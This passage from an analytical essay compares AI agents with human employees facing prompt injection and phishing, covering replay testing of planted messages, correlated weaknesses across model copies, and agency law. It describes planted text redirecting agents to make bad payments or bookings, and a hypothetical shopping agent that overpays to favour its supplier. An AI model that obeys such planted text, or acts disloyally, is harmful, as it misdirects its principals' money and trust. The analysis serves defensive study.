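More detailed logging won't close this gap, because logs can't show what would have happened without the page. Wang and colleagues recommend that designers spend their money on the ability to replay runs instead of on recording every token. They also warn against treating the agent's stated reasoning as an observation of what caused its action. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory it never mentions. An employer has much the same difficulty when asking a bookkeeper to explain a mistake.

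Replay can test for a cause. The tester restores the context c from just before the payment, runs the model many times with the suspect message x and many times without it, and calculates

effect of x = P(payment | c) − P(payment | c without x).

The repetitions are necessary because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the agent makes the bad payment in 90 of 200 runs with the message and 2 of 200 without it. The increase from 1 to 45 percent is strong evidence that the message mattered.

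This test can mislead if two messages contain the same false account number. Removing only one leaves the other in place, so each appears to have almost no effect, and the tester has to remove both to find the cause. Replay also becomes less exact once the agent does something different from before. If it makes a new search, the log contains no reply to it, and the website may have changed since the original run, so the tester has to simulate the reply. Replay requires the original version of the model too, which its developer may have withdrawn.

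### Testing a repair and copying it

The San Diego study shows how hard it is to test a remedy on people. Each employee could be in only one group, and employees differ, so Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points. Someone testing a repair to an agent can run the same model on the same cases with and without the repair, thousands of times if necessary.

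A successful repair can then reach every copy, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did. The medical centre had to teach its employees one at a time, and most of them closed the page. It would also have to start again with every new employee. The ability to repair every copy is the strongest remaining part of the optimists' comparison, and it doesn't depend on choosing what the agent reads.

A firm that uses an agent usually depends on the model's developer for this advantage. The firm can change the agent's permissions and instructions, but only the developer can retrain a closed model. Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse at ordinary work, whereas teaching a bookkeeper about phishing won't make them worse at paying invoices.

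### Many copies with the same weakness

Copying spreads a weakness as efficiently as a repair. Employees share weaknesses too, as the email about the vacation policy demonstrated, and the phishing data allow a rough estimate of how much. Let p be the click rate of an email, which varies from one email to another with average p̄. The correlation between two employees who receive the same email is then

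ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

or about 0.07 for the ten emails. In a group of N people, the share who click varies from email to email as much as it would among

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

people whose clicks were unrelated. For a thousand employees this is only about 14. A workforce therefore offers less variety than its size suggests.

The correlation is probably higher for copies of one model, though it depends on how much their tasks and instructions differ. If it were 0.5, a thousand copies would offer as much variety as two independent workers. A firm could measure the correlation by giving the same planted texts to many of its agents. Using several models would help only partly, since attacks that work on one model often work on others.

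The worst case matters more than the average in this comparison. Even with the most effective phishing email, 69 percent of recipients did not click, and any of them could have warned the security team. If a text redirects every copy of an agent, nothing is left to warn the firm unless it has another check that does not rely on the same model.

Attackers also find agents easier to practise on than employees. A phisher can learn from mass mailings that staff care more about vacations than about passwords, but each attempt risks a report that exposes the scheme. With an agent, attackers can rehearse on a copy of the model without alerting the victim.

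Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, observe that agents might make errors at a greater rate and cost than people because they can act so quickly. They offer no measurements. As an illustration, if nobody notices a fraud for a day, a clerk who pays 20 invoices a day can make at most 20 bad payments, while an agent that pays 20 a minute could make 28,800. A daily spending limit would remove most of this difference, and a principal who notices the fraud can stop every copy of the agent at once.

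### Who answers for the agent

The law also helps an employer who delegates work to a person. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai compare software agents with legal agents, who are people that agree to act for a principal under the principal's control. Because no principal can spell out every instruction, the law gives agents implied authority to do whatever they reasonably understand the task to require.

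In one example, a principal asks an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100 and lets the agent choose the delivery company. If the agent spends $150 and this exceeds its authority, it has to pay the extra $50. A software agent has no money and cannot owe any, so the loss falls on the principal unless a contract or a court makes the developer or the deployer pay. Human agents can also face criminal penalties, which have no equivalent for software.

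Liability may do less to protect against deception than this contrast suggests, because a bookkeeper who has failed to notice a fraud isn't thinking about the penalty. Ho and colleagues cite a smaller experiment in which emails threatening consequences for failing future phishing tests worked as well as training, though both led to only small improvements. The threat of punishment is better suited to deterring a bookkeeper who is tempted to take a bribe.

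A legal agent can usually change the principal's legal position towards the people the agent deals with. Desai and Riedl mention the case of Air Canada, which was liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a fare that the airline did not want to offer. The passenger's position would arguably have been the same if a stranger had planted text that misled the chatbot, since a customer can't see what a company's software has read. Likewise, a firm whose agent books fifty rooms after reading a malicious page may have to settle with an honest hotel before it can pursue whoever wrote the page.

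The other party also needs to know whom the agent represents, so it can decide whether to do business and whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Riedl and Desai say computer science has mostly ignored this question by studying only the user and the agent. Prompt injection makes the question harder to answer, because a firm's agent may be following a stranger's instructions when it sends an email that correctly names the firm as its principal.

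Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and look to engineering for ways to avoid them. They don't think courts should simply apply that law to software. An agent that buys through a merchant's programming interface can make only the requests the interface accepts, and they argue that such limits may be stronger than the legal constraints on human agents. This limits influence, but like other designs that restrict actions, it can still permit the wrong purchase.

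Riedl and Desai also want developers to train agents in loyalty, which the law requires of human agents. They describe a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and pays $450 because the agent's supplier has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer, although the agent's log would contain it.

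In such a dispute, however, the company that supplied the agent may also hold the log. Wang and colleagues found no mention of protection against later changes to the logs in the descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems with such protection. Without it, a user or a hotel that relies on the log as evidence has to trust the company that kept it.
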